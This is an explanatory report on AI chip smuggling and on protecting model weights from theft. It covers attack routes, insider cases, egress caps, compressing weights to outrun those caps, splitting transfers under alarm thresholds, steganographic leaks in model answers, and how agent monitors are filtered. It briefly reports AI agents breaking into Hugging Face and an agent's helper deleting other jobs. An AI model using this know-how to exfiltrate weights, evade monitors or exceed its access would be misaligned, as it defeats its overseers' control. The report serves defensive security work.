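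There was already evidence of leaks by then, though no proof. CNAS notes that Singapore had arrested three men in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The argument that the systems were too heavy to smuggle was also weak. Nvidia sells its chips in much smaller servers too, and The Business Times reports that the Taiwanese defendants allegedly moved large systems with forklifts and shipping containers.

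Nvidia's position changed after the prosecutions of 2026. Techstrong IT (2026) reports that Huang urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance. By October, Nvidia was arguing that diversion was small. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* puts it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and calls it "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power.

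The percentage may be right. Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case, the largest to reach court. But court cases leave out undetected smuggling, and worldwide sales are a poor basis for judging a policy meant to limit China's computing power. Published estimates contradict the comparison with domestic chips. ChinaTalk puts Chinese-made chips at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is about a third of that.

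On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* adds that he blamed a complicated supply chain.

Some of Nvidia's critics have financial interests too. Warren's letter cites Culper Research, a short-seller, and short-sellers profit when a share price falls. Culper alleges that China accounted for over 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, but this figure combines smuggling with sales through South-East Asian intermediaries, so it doesn't measure diversion.

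### Evidence since April 2026

*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US officials believe more than 115,000 restricted chips have been smuggled. That would be 115,000 H100-equivalents if all were H100s and about 290,000 if all were B200s. Both figures are at or below the low end of Epoch AI's range. The officials may know things that outside researchers don't, but their figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher estimates.

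Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on vendors or court cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 study, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 103,000 chips. Some of the gap may come from servers without controlled chips, or from the two countries recording the same shipment differently. The comparison also covers only one route. Even so, it makes a total in the low tens of thousands harder to believe.

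Tom's Hardware reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Lava found them through Nvidia monitoring software that was reachable from outside, but could not tell where the chips physically were. Thirty-two chips would fill only four ordinary servers, and such a search would miss operators who secure their software.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, but doesn't give separate shares for the two. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS paper, so this estimate is not independent of it.

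None of these sources gives a total for smuggling in 2026. Extrapolating from the rise between 2024 and 2025 would be risky, because Epoch AI attributes part of it to the H20 restriction, which the US later lifted. The arrests may have reduced smuggling since then, but the November rule on rented computing power may have given Chinese companies a new reason to buy smuggled chips.

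## How model weights get out: intruders, insiders and suppliers

Only two leaks of a leading model's weights are publicly known, and both happened through people the developer had allowed to have the files, without a break-in. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks anyone could download it. Mistral, a French developer, shared a model with early customers, and a copy known as Miqu appeared online in January 2024. A developer that shares weights this way depends on the security and discipline of every recipient, because it cannot see what recipients do with their copies by monitoring its own network.

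As of early December 2026, no developer of a leading closed model had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because most advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient attackers such as state hacking teams) go undetected for years, according to RAND. National-security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

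### The 38 routes

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 methods a thief could use to reach the weights of a closed model, grouped into nine categories. RAND included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it against a real computer system. It also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few advanced ones that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The example cases come from many industries, so they show that a method works, but not that anyone has used it to steal weights.

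Running unauthorised code means making a computer carry out an attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw. An intruder broke into LastPass, a password-manager company, through a media program on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. The intruder then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password. This second step is a separate category, compromising credentials, and an attacker can sometimes start with it. In 2022 someone broke into Uber and got past its second login check just by deceiving staff.

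Attackers can also undermine the system that checks credentials. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, which issued the digital certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They produced false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

An attacker who finds an unprotected copy can bypass all of these defences. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token, a kind of digital pass, gave broader permission than intended. Nineteen copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, would take up the same amount of space. AI developers are especially prone to this problem because training leaves behind checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model) and researchers may forget to delete temporary copies.

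Some routes exist only in AI systems. Developers build models with large amounts of outside code, much of it written quickly. Someone added a malicious component to a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models, and the component collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Other such routes are tricking a model into running commands, and extraction and distillation, which use a model's answers.

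Keeping weights on a computer with no internet connection helps, but attackers have reached such computers too. The security company ESET identified 17 malicious programs that reached them through USB devices over 15 years, and suspected states were behind all 17. RAND groups this route with eavesdropping and side-channel attacks, which infer information from signals a machine gives off, such as changes in its electricity use. Many experts think these signals carry too little data to leak a whole weights file, but they could reveal the key that decrypts it.

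Physical access ranges from a hidden device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. In a much more ordinary case, an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had a laptop stolen that held copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. RAND lists this case under unprotected copies, since the theft mattered only because the records were on the laptop.

An attacker can get in through a supplier even if the developer's own defences are good. Intruders reached the network of the American retailer Target by first breaking into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to it. A model developer faces the same risk from anyone who provides its equipment or software, or holds its information.

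The last category, human intelligence, covers people who help an attacker because of a bribe, a threat or an existing loyalty. It includes getting a candidate hired at the company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify anonymous critics, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

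### How the experts scored each route

RAND scored the feasibility of each route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists.

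The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then drafted scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Some experts gave only ranges or comments, so each final score is a judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND overruled experts only when known cases contradicted their claim, for example when someone called a route infeasible for attackers who had already used it.

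A score describes a single operation by the most capable attacker in a grade, against an average technology company with basic security. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. So a high score doesn't mean the whole theft is likely. If a theft took three steps and each had a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all three would be 12.5%.

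But attackers can try again. If each attempt at a complete theft had only a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To estimate the real risk, a developer would also need to know how often attackers try and how much better its defences are than the average company's, neither of which the scores provide.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. Side-channel attacks and access to large stocks of zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about) were especially contentious. Most agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific routes were. The scores are therefore least certain for the most dangerous attackers. RAND suspects the scores are too low, because the most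 advanced operations are also the least likely to become public.

### Five security levels

RAND pairs each grade of attacker with a security level (SL). Each level includes all the measures of those below it.

| Level | Should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A second login check; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies |
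| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network; eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could keep out most hackers and still lose its weights to an employee. Reaching SL3 means cutting the number of people who can read the weights, but the experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Developers can partly avoid this choice by giving staff access through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

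RAND judged eight of the 38 routes infeasible for the three weakest grades of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A company could therefore reach SL3 without preparing for any of them. Experts disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

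The levels are guidance, not a certification scheme, and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. An auditor who hears that a developer "meets SL3" should ask which routes the developer has tested and whether any forgotten copy of the weights has weaker protection.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres. He began copying confidential files about three years later, according to the indictment described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 files over roughly a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. The files described the data centres Google used to train AI models. The reported charges concern this technology, not model weights.

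Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023. He allegedly told an internal investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. That week, prosecutors said, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office three times to make it look as if he was there. Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google learned only afterwards that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in China.

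Ding allegedly converted the files to another format before uploading them to his personal account. A check only for exact copies of Google's documents would have missed them, much as a simple file comparison misses a model with rounded parameters. Either the badge records or the outside job, though unrelated to the files, might have prompted Google to examine his uploads sooner.

Police arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors cited his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that his company would help China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express.

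In a separate case, prosecutors accuse three Silicon Valley engineers of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, brought a civil case. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A civil suit lets a company ask a judge to order the return of its files without waiting for prosecutors to act.

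### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years.

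A routine check turned up the recorder, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera there, and it filmed him entering and looking behind the television, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

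Prosecutors also say he repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's own AI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. An internal AI assistant can save an insider a lot of searching, but investigators can use a log of the questions to see what the insider wanted to know.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of which may have involved trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that he had a photograph of a confidential agreement between OpenAI and another company, and that he apparently uploaded some recordings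 to Dropbox. If so, seizing his computer would not have recovered every copy.

Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings, with dozens of meetings captured in three weeks. If all 160 hours date from those weeks, they average more than 10 hours per working day, so the recorder must have run almost continuously. OpenAI had first said that Alfozan planted the device a few days before staff found it. That is too short a time for 160 hours of recordings, so either the device had been there longer or he was also recording in some other way.

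His motive for the alleged recordings is still unclear. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family tried to recruit him for an AI venture. But they have also said he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, and the original complaint does not accuse him of spying. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

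In October, a judge refused bail to a Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI because he might flee. In November, another judge questioned whether he should stay in custody unless prosecutors produced evidence of a more serious crime. He was free on bond by 25 November, according to Combs (2026), *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. Prosecutors have said further charges are possible.

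### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A recorder can capture an explanation of how to train a better model, even though it cannot copy terabytes of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach of the 2024 weights study to algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems significantly better. It identifies 44 routes by which insights can leak, again in nine categories, and defines five security levels.

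A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal an insight, so limits on outgoing data offer little protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead place most emphasis on compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the knowledge their work requires.

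The study's two lowest security levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds measures against insiders and formal classification of secrets. The two highest could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work. These restrictions would make research much slower, since researchers often find improvements by learning what their colleagues have tried. The study leaves each developer to decide which insights are worth protecting at the expense of slower research.

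### Security inside the developers

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had complained to management and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that too many people had access to too much information. Some employees concluded that the company cared more about keeping up with its rivals than about these concerns. They believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily, according to The Indian Express.

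One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Three people also said that researchers often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing models, and that nobody regularly checked these changes for security flaws.

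OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that the main repository does not contain model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The former employees complained mostly about access to code and research, so their complaints do not show that the weights were easy to steal. OpenAI offered no independent test of its defences and did not say which kinds of attacker they could stop, so its reply is not proof that the weights are safe.

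In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard called ASL-3, which was meant to protect weights against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not against the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 is close to RAND's SL3 but leaves out part of the insider protection.

Outsiders have since broken into some systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems including the main code repository. Hacktron AI reported its findings to OpenAI, which said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic and reached internal chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of the company's models. Anthropic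 said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Neither company is reported to have lost weights.

The same month as the Hacktron AI break-in, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

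## Detecting weights as they leave a company's network

A thief who steals weights over a network has to read a very large file and then send it out. Both steps leave traces. To recognise them, a developer needs to know already where its copies of the weights are and how much reading and sending is normal, so most of the work of detection comes before any theft.

### Finding every copy

The defender starts by listing every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups and copies on partners' machines. Anthropic also offers its Claude models through three other companies' cloud services, so a list covering only its own machines would be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), partners that host its models must have equivalent security controls.

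The list should give each copy's location, its owner, the programs that read it and a date for deleting it. The defender then searches all storage for large files that are not on the list. Searching by size works better than looking for exact matches, because someone may have converted or compressed the file. The search can find forgotten checkpoints or a copy that a thief has prepared for sending. This takes researchers little time beyond labelling their checkpoints and explaining why they want to keep old ones.

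### Who and what can read the file

The next step is to cut the number of people and programs that can read the whole weights file. Programs are easy to overlook, but training jobs, backup tools and the servers that answer customers may all have access, and an intruder who takes over one of them gets the same access. Researchers who only test a model's answers can work without the file. The restriction most affects those who study or alter the model's internals, because they may have to wait for someone to build a tool for work they could once do directly. Cutting access makes an unusual read easier to notice, though it doesn't detect anything by itself.

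A developer can require employees who still need access to the weights to get a second person's approval. At Anthropic, an employee who wants to reach the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief with one stolen account would therefore have to deceive or recruit a second person, and a refused request would alert the company. Researchers lose time waiting for approval.

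Approval of requests for weights can become a formality. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, asks staff to approve certain commands before it runs them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says this review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless. A colleague who has approved 200 genuine requests may become just as careless. An auditor can test for this by submitting a few requests with poor reasons and counting the refusals.

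The developer should also log every read of the weights, recording who or what read the file, how many bytes were read, where the data went and which approval covered it. A program can compare the log with the approvals and raise an alarm for any read without one. It can also flag a server that has read the weights twice when it usually loads them only once, at startup. Logging barely slows researchers. The people who manage the weights must not be able to edit the log, because a dishonest one could erase the evidence.

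A company can miss a theft completely if its logs have gaps. ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources, and one of the agent's helpers deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record that could confirm it. If a weights file had been copied instead, staff would not have had even that clue, because copying would not have disrupted anyone's work.

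### Limiting the rate at which data leaves

An egress cap is a limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. Anthropic describes it as the control most specific to protecting weights, because it turns the size of the file into an advantage for the defender. The time a transfer takes is

seconds = bytes × 8 / (bits per second)

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a data-centre connection. It takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

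The cap doesn't prevent the theft, but it gives the defender more time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day. If the transfer takes T days, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T

Suppose monitoring has a 2% chance of detecting the theft each day. A thief who needs 22 hours has a 98% chance of success, while one who needs 93 days has a 15% chance. Without monitoring, the thief succeeds at any speed, so a cap on transfer speed is useful only if someone is also watching the traffic.

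The cap can't be lower than the traffic the business needs. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives about 5,000 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users would receive 300 gigabytes a day, an average of 28 megabits per second. Sending a terabyte at that speed takes a little over three days. A thief could normally use only the capacity that customers left free, but could also hide data inside the model's answers. Images, voice and video need far more capacity than text.

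Compressing the answers before they leave can lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which a small language model outside the protected area restores the text. Earlier methods of this kind shrank text to about a tenth of its size, which would cut the 28 megabits to 2.8 and lengthen the three days to 33. Having a model first rewrite each answer more briefly reduced the text to about 3% of its original size, but customers then get different wording. The small model also adds delay and computing costs.

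The paper's most extreme method sends just ten yes-or-no answers from a strong model to a weak one, which uses them to correct its own work. It is much less convincing as a replacement for full answers. On school mathematics problems that the weak model had failed and the strong one could solve, the weak model got 23% right with this help and 19% right when it answered its own yes-or-no questions.

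Researchers notice a cap on outbound data when they move datasets, results or software out of the protected area. Companies usually respond by granting exceptions, but a thief can use those too, and Anthropic says it is still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls. Setting the cap also helped Anthropic by forcing staff to find out what data was leaving and why.

### Compression, splitting and physical removal

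A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Because a stolen copy doesn't have to run well immediately, the thief can compress them well beyond the usual 4 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues cut a small model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a reduction of about 14 times (they report 16), and then partly retrained it. The retraining used about 0.01% as much data as the original training, and accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%.

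For a model with a trillion parameters, behind a cap of 1 megabit per second and with a 2% daily chance of detection, compression makes a large difference:

| Bits per parameter | File size | Transfer time | Thief's chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 185 days | 2% |
| 8 | 1 TB | 93 days | 15% |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 46 days | 39% |
| 1.15 | 0.14 TB | 13 days | 76% |

The last row is speculative because the model in that experiment had only 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress even better, but for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing the restored model. A cautious defender should still base the cap on the compressed size. Compressing the file takes computing time and usually creates a second large file, so the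 thief risks discovery before sending anything.

Splitting the file defeats caps and alarms that cover only one machine or one day. A hundred machines, each limited to 1 megabit per second, can together send a terabyte in 22 hours. A thief who sends 40 gigabytes a day can take a terabyte in 25 days without triggering an alarm set at 50 gigabytes a day. The cap should therefore apply to the total traffic leaving the protected area, and the monitoring should add up traffic over weeks and by destination as well as by day.

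Physical removal bypasses the network, so the egress monitor records nothing. Copying a terabyte to a portable drive at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. The read log may still show the copying, but otherwise the developer depends on disabled ports, encrypted disks, and checks on people and equipment leaving the building. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security to its published goals because it is building more of its own data centres.

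### Decoys

A decoy is a file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A developer might store a large file of random numbers under the name of an unreleased model, or leave a fake password in a script and have the security team alerted when someone tries it. A decoy can catch intruders who are still exploring, before they move the real weights. Anthropic says it uses honeypots, a general term for such traps, but doesn't describe them.

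Decoy files barely slow researchers down if they are kept out of the folders people work in. The security team has to set the alarm to ignore backup and search programs, which open every file. A decoy is much less likely to catch an insider who knows which file is real, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nobody is stealing weights.

### One thief among 5,000 staff

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is a thief, and a detector checks everyone's activity once a month. The detector catches 99% of thieves and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. Each month, it will almost certainly flag the thief, but it will also flag about 50 innocent people. A person it flags therefore has only about a 2% chance of being the thief.

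A better catch rate would hardly reduce the false alarms, because they come from the large number of innocent people. A detector that caught every thief would still flag 50 innocent people each time it ran. If the company runs it every month, it will produce about 600 false alarms a year, even in years with no thief.

Combining signals works much better if they are independent, meaning that an innocent person who sets off one is no more likely than other innocent people to set off the other. Before any check, the odds that a given employee is the thief are 1 to 4,999. A thief is 99 times as likely as an innocent person to set off the detector, so a flag multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 50. A second independent flag of the same quality multiplies them by 99 again, to about 2 to 1.

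| The company investigates people flagged by | Innocent people flagged | Chance of flagging the thief | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 50 | 99% | 2% |
| Two independent signals | 0.5 | 98% | 66% |
| Two signals that overlap | 10 | 98% | 9% |
| Three independent signals | 0.005 | 97% | 99.5% |

In the overlapping case, a fifth of the innocent people who set off the first signal also set off the second. For example, an engineer who legitimately moves checkpoints at night will trigger alarms for both large transfers and odd hours. Signals from unrelated records are more useful, as with the uploads, badge records and outside company in the Ding case.

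Requiring several signals also lets more thieves through when each signal is weaker than in this example. If each signal catches 70% of thieves, requiring two catches 49%, and requiring three catches 34%. A company can reduce this problem by using the first flag to decide whose records to examine more closely, without treating it as an accusation.

Reducing the number of people who can read the weights raises the chance that a flagged person is the thief as much as adding a second signal does. If only 50 people have access and the thief must be one of them, the 1% false-positive rate produces about 0.5 false alarms, so a flagged person has a 67% chance of being the thief. The calculation fails if someone outside the 50 can reach a forgotten copy.

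Decoys help because innocent people rarely open them. Suppose that one innocent person in 10,000 opens a decoy in a given month, and that a thief has a 30% chance of doing so. The company can expect 0.5 false alarms that month, and someone who opens the decoy has about a 38% chance of being the thief, compared with 2% for someone flagged by the original detector. However, the decoy misses most thieves.

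Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI coding agents shows how many alarms such a system can raise. In February 2026, an AI supervisor was flagging about 10,000 cases a week, according to Anthropic. A second AI model removed common false alarms, and a third tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, the number sent to manual review was about 50, according to ai.rud.is.

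Detection therefore depends almost entirely on the automatic filtering. The supervisor caught between 91% and 100% of the bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests, the largest of which had 187 cases. But Anthropic had not tested the filter that came after the supervisor, so the share of real problems that would have reached a person is unknown.

### What Anthropic says it uses

Anthropic announced its egress cap in May 2025, along with more than 100 other new controls, and called the cap "preliminary". It hoped eventually to set the cap low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. At the time, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. Anthropic said extra reviews of software changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because it used Claude to help with routine reviews, but it published no measurements.

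The February 2026 report lists ten controls for weights, including the cap and two-person approval. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful. Sensitive systems also reject valid credentials if the request comes from an unapproved network, and cloud storage rules stop anyone from saving weights outside the company's protected area. The August report lists the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. Keeping weaknesses from thieves is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge how well the controls work without those caveats. Anthropic also doesn't publish the size of the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how many days a theft would take.

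Anthropic's security standard does not cover "sophisticated" insiders. The company applies this term to anyone who has standing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. Anthropic therefore promises the least protection against the people who use its two-person approval system.

Outsiders have sometimes noticed a problem before the company did. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic after the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic closed it the same day. The contractors got answers from the models but no weights, so an egress cap would not have stopped them. Still, the case shows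 that a company can miss misuse of access for weeks.

A more drastic defence is to keep the weights on an isolated network. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to soon deploy systems that run its models in isolated environments. It has given no figure for the loss. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI agents.

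### Encryption while the model runs

Developers can encrypt weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. On an ordinary rented server, the cloud company that runs the machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing, also called encryption in use, is meant to prevent this. The processor reserves a protected area that other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own, cannot read, and it encrypts data that leaves that area.

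The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. Before releasing the key, the developer's server requires an attestation, the same kind of signed statement used in a location check. If the statement shows a genuine chip running exactly the approved software, the server sends the key to the protected area, and the model can start. If someone has changed the software, the server withholds the key and the weights remain unreadable.

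Confidential computing hides the weights from the cloud operator, and it can also hide customers' questions and the model's answers. The operator can still see how many chips the model occupies, and when and how much data goes in and out. Physical attacks have broken some versions of confidential computing, so the developer still has to trust whoever controls the building.

Confidential computing also does little against the developer's own staff. An insider who can get a malicious program approved, or take the key from the key server, can still obtain the weights, so program approvals and key access need the same two-person approval and logging as the weights file. Researchers also can no longer freely inspect a running model's memory to find out why it failed. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing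 at every stage of model development, but this study was not one of the two long-term security projects it chose that April.

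## Detecting weights hidden in a model's answers

An egress cap has to let the model's answers through, because customers pay for them. An intruder who controls a server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights file in those answers by altering some of the words, a technique called steganography. A partner posing as a customer would collect the answers and reassemble the file. The altered answers could still read normally, so customers would have no reason to complain.

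A large service sends out enough text to make weights hidden in its answers a concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2024 that ChatGPT produced about 100 billion words a day.

### Repeating a sample of the work

A defence published in November 2025 relies on a model's answers being much more predictable than they look. A model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the sampler picks one, with some randomness so that answers vary. The randomness comes from a seed, a starting number that a computer uses to generate a fixed series of random-looking numbers. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens.

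The check has four steps:

1. The company records every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. A separate, trusted machine (the verifier) selects some of these records at random.
3. The verifier works out which token the seed should have produced at each position and compares it with the token the server sent.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are larger or more frequent than normal.

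The verifier processes the prompt and the recorded answer together, and calculates what should have come next after each word the server sent. It does not write the whole answer again, because a single different word would change everything after it. A model can do these calculations for all positions at once, so checking is often three to five times faster than writing, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which develops the method for scoring differences.

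### Why honest machines disagree

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens when the chip adds another 4. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

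The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the server processes together. Changing the order changes the rounding errors, which slightly shifts the tokens' scores. This usually matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

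Commercial services may be less predictable than a laboratory server. The developers of the November 2025 defence sent one prompt 1,000 times to OpenAI's 4o-mini model with a fixed seed. Answers that had matched so far split in two at about 5% of the points they passed through, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model the developers ran themselves.

### Setting the tolerance

The verifier must distinguish rounding differences from deliberate changes. A common type of sampler adds a random bonus to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines the bonuses, so the verifier can recalculate them. It then measures the gap between the highest total and the total for the token the server sent, which is zero if the server sent the expected token. A small gap could be due to rounding, but a large one is unlikely to have an innocent cause.

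If rounding errors follow a bell curve, the verifier can turn the gap into a likelihood score:

score = log Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

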